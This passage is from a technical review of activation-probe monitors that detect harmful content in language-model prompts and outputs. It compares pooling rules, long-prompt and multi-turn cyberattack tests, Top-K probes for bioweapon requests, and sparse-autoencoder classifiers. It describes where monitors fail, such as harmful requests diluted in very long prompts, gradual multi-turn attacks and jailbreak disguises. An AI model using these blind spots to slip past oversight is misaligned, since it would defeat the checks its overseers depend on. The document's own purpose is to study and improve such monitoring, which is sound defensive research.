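The researchers applied the trained classifier to individual tokens and show the 250 it scored as most harmful and the 250 it scored as safest. This demonstrates that the classifier can score individual tokens, but checking whether the scores are right would require comparing them with human labels.

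SIREN can also score unfinished text by averaging the activations up to the current token. On Think, where annotators had marked the span in which each trace became unsafe, SIREN caught more traces than the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, both at the end of that span and up to 256 tokens later. But the test measured only the share of unsafe traces caught, and all the traces came from harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged every trace would have had a perfect score.

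### Swapping activations between two prompts

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, changed activations to see which ones affect the output. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran both prompts through open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then repeated the harmful run with some activations replaced by those from the harmless run. The effect of a replacement is

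effect = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(changed) − P(harmless)|

Each P is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all possible tokens. If the two original runs are 1.2 apart and the replacement reduces the distance to 0.9, the effect is 0.3. A positive effect means the replacement made the output more like the output for the harmless prompt.

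The researchers divided each prompt into quarters and replaced activations with their counterparts from the harmless run. Replacements in the last quarter had by far the largest effect. At its peak, the effect of replacing one token's activation was almost as large as that of replacing the whole quarter. But the effect was much smaller when they copied one token's harmless activation to every position in its quarter. They conclude that no single token carries the full harmful effect.

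One activation could still summarize a passage despite this result, because an activation also contains information about its own word and position. Copying the activation for "book" over those for "how", "to" and "make" removes information that the model needs, even if all four activations contained the same summary. If anything, the strong effect of replacing one token in its own place is evidence that a well-placed activation can contain most of what matters for the next word.

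The last quarter also matters partly because of how the prompts were written. The bomb and book prompts are almost identical before the last word. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations are identical until the prompts diverge, and swapping identical activations has no effect.

The experiment has a more serious problem. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, copying the harmless run's residual stream into every position of one layer should make all later computation identical to that run, so the effect should be as large as possible at every layer. Ganguli and Moraffah instead report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last. The cause could be misaligned positions, if the prompts differed in length, or an error in the procedure. The comparison between tokens and groups used the same procedure, so it should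 carry little weight until someone explains the discrepancy. It also covers only how prompts affect the next token, while a harm monitor has to judge long outputs.

### Carrying a theme forward or looking it up

Passage-level information is probably present in some activations and missing from others, because attention lets a model retrieve earlier parts of the text when they affect the next word. The model doesn't need to copy a summary of the story into every activation. In a battle scene, the activation at "the" may need to contain little besides grammatical information, while predicting the next verb may depend on who is fighting.

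Der and colleagues describe evidence for both patterns. They observe that concept features often fire at scattered positions, and they cite a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that the activation at a full stop contains summary information about the preceding sentence that other positions don't contain. Geva and colleagues (2023) similarly found that when a name spans several tokens, information about the person or thing gathers at the last one. Der and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that some signals, including those related to a model's persona, are spread across many tokens.

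Their own measurements show that an average over a turn looks quite different from a typical activation within it. An autoencoder trained on single tokens had a relative error of 0.162 when reconstructing single tokens and 0.355 when reconstructing averages over whole turns. If every activation were mostly a summary of the turn with a little detail about the current word, the two errors should be closer. The comparison is indirect because an average mixes the features of many tokens, and the autoencoder may have had too few active features to represent them all.

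*Priors in Time*, by Lubana and colleagues (2025), offers a way to separate context from what is new. As Der and colleagues describe it, Lubana and colleagues share the objection that standard autoencoders treat tokens as independent, and they propose splitting each activation into two parts:

activation = part predictable from past context + new part

Suppose the first number in an activation represents violence and the second represents something about the current word. Halfway through a battle scene, the activation predicted from the earlier text might be (3, 1), while the actual activation is (3.2, 4). The difference, (0.2, 3), is the new part, and it is mostly about the current word because the violence was almost entirely predictable. A monitor for themes could mainly use the predictable part, and a monitor for leaked passwords could mainly use the new part.

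This split suits streaming better than subtracting the average of the whole turn, which Der and colleagues tried in one design, because that average can't be computed until the model finishes the turn. A prediction from past context is available at every token.

But the predictable part will also include some grammar, because a plural noun is likely after "one of the" in any kind of text. A theme can also be partly new, for instance when a calm story suddenly turns violent.

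Predictability also doesn't show how the information reached the current token. The model might look up the theme again at each token, or it might build on a summary it stored at an earlier one. A probe works equally well in both cases, as long as the theme is in the activation when the probe reads it. The probe has trouble if the model looks up the theme at only some tokens.

Luo and colleagues measured that, in natural documents, a feature's effect after 100 tokens was about 23% of its one-token value, which falls between a lasting signal and a purely local one. That figure is an average, so the signal could weaken steadily at every token, or stay strong at a few tokens and vanish at the rest. These two cases would require different monitors, because averaging across tokens suits a steady weak signal but dilutes one that appears only at full stops. Plotting a probe's accuracy at each position,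 separately for full stops and other tokens, would help distinguish them.

### Information that is present but hard to read

Where a probe reads from also makes a large difference. He and colleagues trained the same kind of linear probe on three types of activation: the residual stream, the outputs of the attention heads and the outputs of the MLPs. In each case they joined the activations from all layers. On requests about chemical weapons, the MLP outputs gave the best log-space AUROC on all three models they tested. The table shows how far the best type was ahead of the residual stream:

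| Model | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP, by 12 points | Attention, by 1.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP, by 6.6 points | MLP, by 3.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | MLP, by 10.9 points | Attention, by 2.4 points |

The researchers' new method of pooling token scores improved on that of Cunningham and colleagues by 1.6 to 7.9 points in chemistry. MLP and attention outputs also had an advantage in chemistry with other pooling methods, so their advantage doesn't depend on the new method.

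He and colleagues conclude that the residual stream consistently does worse, but their biology results are more mixed. On Llama, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points, but the residual stream beat the MLP outputs by two. Someone building a monitor would have to test each activation type on the model and kind of harm in question.

An MLP computes its output from the residual stream at the same token, so these differences can't come from extra information about the text in the MLP outputs. But the MLP's nonlinear transformation can turn a pattern that no weighted sum could detect into one that a linear probe can detect. In the example with (1, −1) and (−1, 1), an MLP could compute whether the signs differ and output the result as a single number.

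The MLP then adds this number to the residual stream, where a probe may have trouble separating it from everything the earlier layers added. A probe that reads all layers can subtract one layer's residual stream from the next, but this gives only the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, which a linear probe can't fully separate. The probe also needs training data to learn the subtraction.

The same difficulty applies to sparse features. Bhalla and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on the residual stream of a single layer. If a feature for violence stops activating in the middle of a battle scene, the activation at that token may therefore still contain the information, or the information may be easier to read at another layer.

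## How combined scores behave as the text gets longer

A probe gives hundreds or thousands of scores for one answer. If the evidence of harm is strong at some tokens and missing at others, the probe's accuracy depends heavily on how the monitor combines, or pools, those scores. Two pooling rules that give similar results on a paragraph can give completely different results on a very long prompt.

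### The pooling formulas

Let z(t) be the probe's logit at token t in a text of T tokens, and let z̄(t) be the mean of the last M logits up to token t. Cunningham and colleagues use M = 16.

| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | [z(1) + … + z(T)] / T |
| Maximum | the largest z(t) |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ w(t)·z(t), with w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)) |
| Attention-weighted | Σ w(t)·z(t), with w(t) = exp(m(t)) / Σ exp(m(s)) |
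| Rolling window | the largest z̄(t) |
| Top-K | the mean of the K largest z̄(t) |

In attention-weighted pooling, m(t) is a second weighted sum of the activation, with its own learned weights. The probe can therefore learn how harmful a token is separately from how much the token should count, whereas softmax weighting uses one number for both.

Four tokens with logits of −4, −4, +8 and −4 have a mean of −1 and a maximum of +8. Softmax weighting also gives almost exactly +8, because exp(8) is far larger than exp(−4). The means of the two-token windows are −4, +2 and +2, so rolling-window pooling gives +2. Top-2 pooling also gives +2, because the high token falls in both of the top windows.

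All of these rules can update the score as the text grows with little extra computation. For attention weighting, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that two running totals are enough. At each new token, the monitor adds exp(m)·z to one total and exp(m) to the other, then divides the first by the second.

If a monitor stops an answer as soon as its pooled score crosses a threshold, its decision depends on the maximum score over time, whichever pooling formula it uses. With mean pooling, the score after three or four tokens averages only those few values, so random false alarms would cluster at the start of the answer.

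### Dilution and accumulated false alarms

Suppose that scores on harmless tokens are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmful text also contains 50 adjacent harmful tokens, whose scores have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation.

In a 1,000-token text, the 50 tokens raise the mean score by 50 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.15. The standard error of the mean is 1/√1,000 = 0.032, so the mean is about 4.7 standard errors above zero, which is easy to detect. In a 100,000-token text, the same 50 tokens raise the mean by only 0.0015. The standard error falls to 0.0032, so the mean is only 0.47 standard errors above zero. This dilution happens because the signal is inversely proportional to the length of the text, while the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the length.

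The maximum is unaffected by the harmless tokens' average, but it tends to rise with length because every harmless token is another chance for a high score. The largest harmless score averages about 3.2 in 1,000 tokens and 4.4 in 100,000. To keep false alarms at 1% of texts, the operator has to raise the threshold from about 4.3 to 5.2 over that range. The largest of the 50 harmful scores also averages about 5.2, so it exceeds the higher threshold only about half the time.

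A 16-token mean avoids both problems in this example. Averaging 16 independent scores cuts the standard deviation to 0.25, so the highest window in 100,000 harmless tokens is at most about 1.1 on average. Windows inside the harmful passage average 3. These are the shares of harmful texts that each rule would catch at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Pooling | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
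| Mean | 99% | 3% |
| Maximum | over 99% | 50% |
| Largest 16-token mean | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The window works because the harmful tokens are adjacent. If they were 2,000 tokens apart, each would raise the score of any window containing it by only 3/16, or about 0.19, which is less than the random variation in window scores. The plain maximum would still detect half of such texts.

Softmax weighting delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. A token that scores 3 units higher gets about 20 times the weight, so the 50 harmful tokens receive about half the total weight in the 1,000-token text but only 1% in the longer one.

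False alarms also accumulate in a monitor with a fixed threshold. If each harmless token has a 1-in-10,000 chance of crossing it, the chance that at least one token does so in 2,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000 = 0.18

An error rate of 0.01% per token therefore becomes 18% per 2,000-token answer. To flag only 0.1% of harmless answers of that length, the monitor would need a per-token error rate of about 1 in 2 million.

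### When neighbouring scores rise together

In practice, neighbouring tokens have correlated scores because they share a topic and most of their context. One benefit is that false alarms are concentrated in fewer answers. If they come in runs of ten tokens, the same per-token error rate affects about 2% of 2,000-token answers instead of 18%.

But it also makes averaging much less effective. If every pair of scores in an M-token window has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their mean is

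√((1 + (M − 1)·ρ) / M)

With M = 16 and ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of a window's mean score is 0.73, nearly three times the 0.25 for independent scores. If we treat 100,000 harmless tokens as 6,250 separate windows, the highest window mean will be about 2.7, close to the harmful passage's mean of 3.

A systematic error is worse still, because smoothing removes only random errors. In a harmless lecture on vaccine production, dense with technical terms, 200 tokens in a row might average 2 because the probe has learned to associate the names of viruses with weapons. Every 16-token mean in that passage would be close to 2, well above the threshold of about 1.3 that would be enough if the scores were independent. A 200-token mean would also be close to 2, and it would vary less.

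He et al. identify false alarms on harmless expert discussions as a main weakness of streaming probes for biological and chemical weapons. These discussions share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests, and probes can learn to react to it. He et al. note that the false alarms persisted even though Cunningham et al. had already trained on a substantial amount of harmless technical text. Fang et al. suggest that vocabulary also led the token-supervised guards to flag responses before any unsafe text appeared, although the guards could instead have flagged them because of the prompt.

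### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

The best evidence on length comes from the Gemini study, published in January 2026. It tests prompts rather than outputs, so it shows how pooling behaves on long text but not how well a monitor would judge a long answer.

The researchers trained their cyberattack probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a separate set of short prompts, which they also used to set the threshold.

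They then tested the probes on much longer prompts, which they built by combining a request with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They also tested multi-turn conversations, in which attacks start innocently and become malicious over several messages. The harmless conversations discussed security in a similar way but never became malicious.

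| Detector | Long: attacks missed | Long: harmless flagged | Multi-turn: attacks missed | Multi-turn: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention-weighted | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Maximum of an exponential average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Sum of 10 maxima | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |
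| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The mean probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks, so its failure on long ones is a clear case of dilution.

Attention weighting failed in the same way. The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 87.88% of the attacks, although the paper's text says that attention probes flag too many long prompts. The formula explains the misses. If 50 harmful tokens each have an m(t) 8 units above the rest, each gets about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they get 99% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 14% in a 900,000-token prompt. Training only on short prompts does little to increase the difference in m(t), because the harmful tokens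 already get nearly all the weight.

The probes based on maxima have several "heads", each a separate set of learned weights that scores every token, and they add up the highest score from each head. Each head's highest score tends to rise with length, so the sum can rise a great deal, and a threshold chosen on short prompts doesn't allow for that. With 20 heads, the probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. With 10 heads, the same design flagged 7.76%. The number of heads may not account for the whole difference, because the performance of these probes varied widely between random starting points.

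The researchers selected a design that combines attention weighting with a rolling window. It takes an attention-weighted average of the scores in each window of 10 tokens, and the highest average becomes the text's score. Because the weights add up to one within each window, the other 899,990 tokens in a 900,000-token text cannot dilute that window's average. The design missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts.

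These percentages come from fairly small samples. Nearly all of the long-attack figures are multiples of 1/231, so the test probably used 231 attacks, of which the selected probe missed seven. The percentages also depend on the threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight in choosing the threshold, the selected probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts. The mean probe missed all the attacks.

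An automated search produced a similar result. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to improve an ordinary attention probe. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that uses both the highest and the lowest values across the text. This probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts, and its overall performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected design. This result is weaker evidence about generalizing from short prompts to long ones, because the search used some long prompts to choose between programs.

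### What training on long prompts costs

Attention weighting can work on long prompts if the probe trains on them. The version trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and had an overall weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected design. The earlier problem came from weights learned on short prompts.

But this made training 22 times as expensive. A million-token prompt has a million activation vectors, and the full set of long prompts didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to load it in pieces throughout training. A rolling window gets most of the benefit without this cost, which matters to a company that retrains its probes for every new model or type of misuse.

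### Length is easier than multi-turn conversation

No pooling rule did well on the multi-turn conversations. The selected probe missed 26.25% of the attacks and flagged 11.48% of the harmless conversations. Taking the maximum of an exponential average cut the misses to 5.41% but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the entire conversation, missed 13.51% and flagged 19.67%.

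In the long prompts, a complete harmful request is surrounded by unrelated code, so a detector only has to pick out that request. In a multi-turn attack, the harm may depend on several messages taken together. A detector that uses a 10-token window can catch this only if the language model's attention has already brought the relevant information to those tokens.

Another possible cause is the shortage of multi-turn attacks in the training data, where they made up only 41 of the 3,175 examples. The sample of harmless conversations was also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 61, of which the selected probe would have flagged seven.

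### Requiring several windows to agree

In April 2026, He and colleagues proposed a method aimed at false alarms on technical vocabulary. They start from the 16-token means of Cunningham and colleagues but replace the softmax-weighted loss with Top-K pooling, with K = 8. During training, the probe's prediction for an exchange is

z(exchange) = mean of the 8 largest z̄(t)

The probe therefore scores an exchange as harmful only if eight windows score high, and as harmless only if the average of the eight highest-scoring windows is low.

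They add a penalty on uneven scores, which applies only to harmless exchanges:

penalty = Σ p(t)·(z̄(t) − μ)² / Σ p(t), with p(t) = σ(z̄(t)/2)

Here μ is the average of the window scores, weighted by p(t). The penalty is the variance of the window scores, with more weight on the higher ones. In a hypothetical harmless exchange with 92 windows at −4 and 8 at +2, the ordinary variance is 2.6, but the weighted variance is 8.2 because the eight high windows get about a third of the weight. The researchers multiply the penalty by 0.01, so it adds 0.08 to a training loss of 2.13. The penalty is a small correction, and the Top-K rule has most of the effect.

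The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges because the evidence in a harmful exchange can appear in separate places, such as a request at the start and instructions much later. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well lowered accuracy in chemistry on all three models.

### How much agreement eight windows require

He and colleagues describe their method as requiring evidence from several parts of a text. The formula requires much less than that. The windows overlap, and a 16-token window that ends one token later shares 15 of its tokens with the one before. Eight consecutive windows cover only

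16 + 7 = 23 tokens

One sentence full of virus names can therefore fill all eight places.

The 16-token mean provides all the protection against a single extreme token, and top-8 pooling adds none. Each token in the middle of a text belongs to 16 windows, so one token scoring +12 among tokens scoring −4 gives 16 windows the same mean of −3. The average of the eight highest window means is therefore the same as the single highest.

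The two rules differ on runs of intermediate length. For a run of 16 tokens at +4 among tokens at −4, the highest window score is +4. The eight best windows contain 14 of the high tokens on average, so Top-8 pooling gives +3. For a run of 23 or more tokens, both rules give +4.

To require evidence from separate regions, a probe would have to choose windows that don't overlap, or leave a minimum gap between them. He et al. did not test either. They found that using 8 windows (K = 8) worked better than using 4 or 16, and they suggest that 16 windows bring in too much irrelevant text.

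### Results on biology and chemistry

The method worked well, whatever the explanation. The table gives the log-space AUROC, which concentrates on low false-positive rates, in percent. It averages two biology test sets:

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rolling attention | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 |
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
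| Softmax-weighted loss, with penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Top-8 | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top-8, with penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Switching to Top-8 pooling added 12 to 17 points, and the penalty added another 2 to 3.

The paper's headline result is a 35.55% gain in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. This almost certainly means percentage points, even though the abstract says "relative to strong streaming baselines". The accompanying 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC is exactly the difference between 82.15 and 65.35 in the Llama column, which would be about 26% as a relative gain.

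Most of the gain comes from one of the two test sets, Anthropic's own collection of harmful and harmless biology conversations, which outsiders can't examine. On Qwen3, Top-8 with the penalty scored 66.88 on that set, while the averages imply about 35 for the softmax-weighted loss. On the other set, which combines red-teaming attacks with harmless everyday conversations from WildChat, it scored 94.07, compared with 86.66 for the softmax-weighted loss. The method helps most when the harmless texts are about biology too, as it was designed to.

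The gains were smaller in chemistry. The paper's summary reports gains of 1.6 to 7.9 points over the softmax-weighted loss, but its dataset-by-dataset results show average gains of only 1.7 to 2.8 points. On Llama, the gain was about the same size as the variation between training runs. On Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the gains were about 3.5 points, so the advantage doesn't seem to disappear in larger models.

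### Keywords and long expert conversations

To test directly how the probes react to vocabulary, the researchers had a language model put 64 biological terms into innocent requests, such as crossword clues, translations and questions about word origins. They kept 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly harmless. Every probe did worse when these prompts served as the harmless texts. Top-8 pooling with the penalty beat the softmax-weighted loss by 1.5 points of ordinary AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3, but on each model another method scored higher than both.

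A language model fine-tuned as a classifier lost about as much accuracy as the probes did, so using a second model to read the exchange doesn't by itself prevent false alarms caused by keywords.

The probe with the softmax-weighted loss flags a novelist who asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is too close to the real virus for a fictional disease, but the new probe does not. Most of the probes also flag players who ask how to spread a virus in *Plague Inc.*, a strategy game about infecting the world. Those requests describe a plan for spreading disease in sentence after sentence, so requiring more high-scoring windows doesn't stop the probes from flagging them.

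Long expert conversations cause the same problem as the vaccine lecture. He et al. report that their probe still performs worse on professional dialogue full of technical terms, especially over many turns, because sustained technical discussion can produce the same steady scores as sustained malicious planning. A monitor would need activations that distinguish the two purposes, and no pooling rule can create that distinction if the token scores don't contain it.

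### Shorter texts on general topics

On short texts, simpler pooling does as well or better. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as medical or financial advice. Using Llama 3.3 70B, they compared six pooling rules on datasets that differed from the training data. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them. A probe on the last token alone did consistently worse.

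They suggest that a conversation's stakes often depend on every token, and that only these three rules use every token. The plain maximum and the maximum of 40-token means performed nearly as well only on a set of medical dialogues, where they suspect particular words reveal the answer.

He et al. tested their method on the same six datasets, whose texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for their weapons exchanges. Top-8 pooling with the penalty averaged 66.5 on Llama, slightly above the softmax-weighted loss (65.9) but below mean pooling (67.1) and attention weighting (69.7). It came first on only one dataset. A fine-tuned classifier scored 74.0.

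They attribute this to shorter texts and to a vaguer definition of what the probe should detect. The first explanation fits how averaging dilutes evidence. If 50 of 300 tokens carry the evidence, a mean over the whole text still gives them a sixth of the weight, so discarding the rest gains little. If the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, discarding most of the windows also discards evidence.

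### Pooling on model outputs

Three studies published in 2026 compare pooling rules on texts of more ordinary length, two of them on model outputs. They do not agree on which rule is best.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies how to detect false statements in long factual answers. Max pooling beat mean pooling on all three language models, with limits of both 256 and 1,024 tokens. On Mistral-Nemo, its lead grew from 8.1 AUROC points at 256 tokens to 12.1 at 1,024. Dilution would produce this growth, since one invented date can make an answer false but counts for less in the mean as the answer gets longer. However, the prompts and the share of false answers also changed with the limit, as the paper notes, and on another model the lead shrank slightly.

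*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes to reproduce a guard model's verdicts on responses, and found that attention weighting did consistently worse than a plain mean. When the researchers moved probes from one language model to another on BeaverTails, the gap between the two methods was small for short responses and large for long ones. Balancing the classes and restricting the size of the weights narrowed the gap but didn't close it. On a second dataset, after balancing, the gap was largest for medium-length responses. Attention weighting has more to learn than a mean, and it can learn weights that don't carry over to new data.

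*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that a probe's training has to match how its scores are pooled. The researchers fitted probes to the activation at the last token of each text and then applied them to every token. Taking the maximum of those scores lowered AUROC in all six cases, by as much as 0.10 for truthfulness, while taking the mean made no significant difference. A probe trained only on last tokens can give meaningless scores at other tokens, and taking the maximum selects the highest of these. The researchers did not test probes trained for maximum pooling, so the results are little evidence of how those would perform.

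### Why the Google and Anthropic studies favour different rules

The Gemini researchers used the highest-scoring window, while He and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, averaged eight windows and penalized spikes. The two groups were trying to avoid different errors.

In Google's study, the main risk was that a probe would miss a short harmful request among up to a million tokens of unrelated code. The study's error measure also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question, so a probe that reacts to security vocabulary is penalized little if it ignores ordinary code and chat. The exchanges studied by He and colleagues were about 3,000 tokens long, so the surrounding text diluted harmful content less. Many of their harmless texts came from biology and chemistry, and the technical vocabulary in these texts was the main source of error.

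Their retrained version of Google's probe supports this explanation. With everyday conversations as the harmless texts, it scored 93.41 on Llama, against 96.00 for their own method, and 97.22 on Gemma 2, against 95.24. But on the biology conversations with Llama, it scored 19.58, against 68.29 for their method. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they designed that method for this kind of data and trained Google's probe on activations from all layers, whereas Google had used one layer.

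The two studies also treat thresholds differently. Google set each threshold on short prompts and kept it for long ones, so any rise in scores with length counted as an error. He et al. measured how well each probe ranks the texts in a test set, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, so a probe whose scores rise on all long texts can still rank them well.

Top-8 pooling might also work on very long texts. K stays at 8 regardless of length, so the score isn't diluted, and in the example with independent scores it would separate the two kinds of text about as well as the single highest window. He et al. did not test it at that length. Neither study tested long outputs with harmless technical language throughout, where both dangers would be present.

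## Whether sparse features detect harm better than ordinary probes

If a vaccine lecture and a weapons plan get the same token scores, no pooling rule can separate them. Sparse features might give better scores. To use them, researchers run the activations through a sparse autoencoder and build the detector from its features, instead of fitting a weighted sum to the raw activations.

The simplest sparse-feature detector applies a threshold to one feature. For example, a monitor might flag any text in which a "violent behaviour" feature exceeds a strength of 5. Most researchers use many features. They reduce each feature to one number per text, often its highest strength at any token, and train a classifier on those numbers. To choose the features, they usually compare average strengths on harmful and harmless texts and keep the features with the largest differences.

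Feature labels could make such a detector easier to check, since a reviewer could see whether a flag came from a feature for poisons or one for chemistry homework. A classifier on 16 features also has far fewer weights to learn than a probe on thousands of raw activation values. It might therefore need fewer labelled examples, and it is less able to learn accidental patterns that don't hold in new data.

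On the other hand, an autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so it may discard information about harm. Harm may also be split among many features that each cover part of it and fire on harmless text too.

In principle, features can still reveal patterns that a linear probe misses, because the encoder applies a nonlinear step that sets weak features to zero. In the earlier example, an activation's two numbers, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 or −1 and have different signs exactly when a passage is harmful. If one feature has strength max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁), their strengths add up to 2 for harmful passages and 0 for harmless ones. Only experiments can show whether detection with real autoencoders gains more from this nonlinear step than it loses to reconstruction error.

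### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published an early comparison, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained sparse-feature classifiers and ordinary probes on synthetic prompts to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

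On Claude 3 Sonnet, with an autoencoder of a million features, max-pooled features did best on the synthetic prompts, while raw activations did slightly better on the human-written ones. The researchers suspect that pooling makes the classifier overfit. Pooling gives it about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using only the last token, and so more ways to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

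Features had their clearest advantage on a synthetic dataset that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The classifier using features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. However, the researchers had weighted the autoencoder's training data heavily toward biology. To get the same advantage in detecting violent threats, an operator might have to train another autoencoder with extra text about violence.

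The experiments also show that an autoencoder's features can leave out a lot of information. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding a prediction based on the reconstruction error brought performance level with raw activations. A classifier that used only the reconstruction error did about as well as one that used the features. The researchers did not investigate why, but they suggest that the training penalty shrinks every feature, leaving part of each one in the error.

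### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. Few of these tasks concern harm, so the study mainly tests whether sparse features are good inputs for classifiers in general.

For each task, they trained classifiers on either 16 or 128 sparse features of Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. Their baselines were five standard methods on raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe) and a small neural network. They then tried every method, picked the one that did best on validation data and used it on new examples, as a practitioner might. This avoids the common mistake of training many feature-based classifiers and reporting whichever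 did best on the test set.

With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked a feature-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour features. Having features available gave no meaningful improvement on average when they cut the training data to as few as two examples or varied the class balance. When they deliberately mislabelled up to half of the training examples, a feature-based classifier did no better than logistic regression. This is strong evidence against the idea that features reduce the need for labels.

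Features also transferred badly to new data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result on translated prompts, but Bricken and colleagues' classifier could use many features from the whole prompt, so it could still work if some of them failed in Korean.

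### Why pooling favoured features

The two studies also pooled differently. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each feature over the text and, for comparison, did the same with each raw activation value. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to raw activations, because a single activation value usually has no meaning by itself.

Suppose that x₁ − x₂ measures harm. A harmful text has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a harmless one has two tokens with activations (3, 3) and (0, 0). Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens gives (3, 3) for both texts, so no classifier that uses only these maxima can separate them. A feature with strength max(0, x₁ − x₂) reaches 3 in the harmful text and 0 in the harmless one, so its maximum separates them. An ordinary probe that scores each token and then takes the highest score also separates them.

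Kantamneni and colleagues tested how pooling across tokens affects the comparison between sparse features and ordinary probes. When both used only the last token, features won on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled features beat last-token probes on 19.6%. The features' share fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the probes attention-weighted pooling and let each method choose between its pooled and last-token versions. The exact shares are uncertain because they appear to rest on only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the pattern suggests that much of the features' apparent advantage came from using the whole text while the probes used only the last token.

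*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those its two lead researchers had posted a few months earlier.

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task much closer to monitoring. They trained classifiers to recognize prompts in which a user wants something harmful, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). They also turned harmful prompts into nearly identical harmless ones, for example by asking how many words the harmful text contained. A detector that reacted only to dangerous words would wrongly flag these.

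The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the classifiers had not seen. Linear probes on raw activations were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers with about 20 features were nearly perfect on data like their training set but did distinctly worse on the new data. The best single feature could not fit even the training data. The researchers had expected features to do better than probes on the new data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have trouble learning irrelevant patterns.

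The autoencoders had learned mostly from ordinary text, so the researchers fine-tuned them on chatbot conversations. This closed only about half of the gap between sparse-feature probes and ordinary probes. Linear probes trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

It is unclear from these results why no single feature worked. The model might not represent harmful intent as one concept, so the probe would have to combine many concepts to detect it. Or the model might have such a concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. In either case, the probe is the better choice for an operator who only wants to catch harmful requests.

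Max pooling helped less here than in Anthropic's study. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model collects information about the request at the token that ends the user's message, so a detector gains little from reading other tokens. A response that turns violent halfway through may have no such token until it ends, so pooling could help more in streaming detection.

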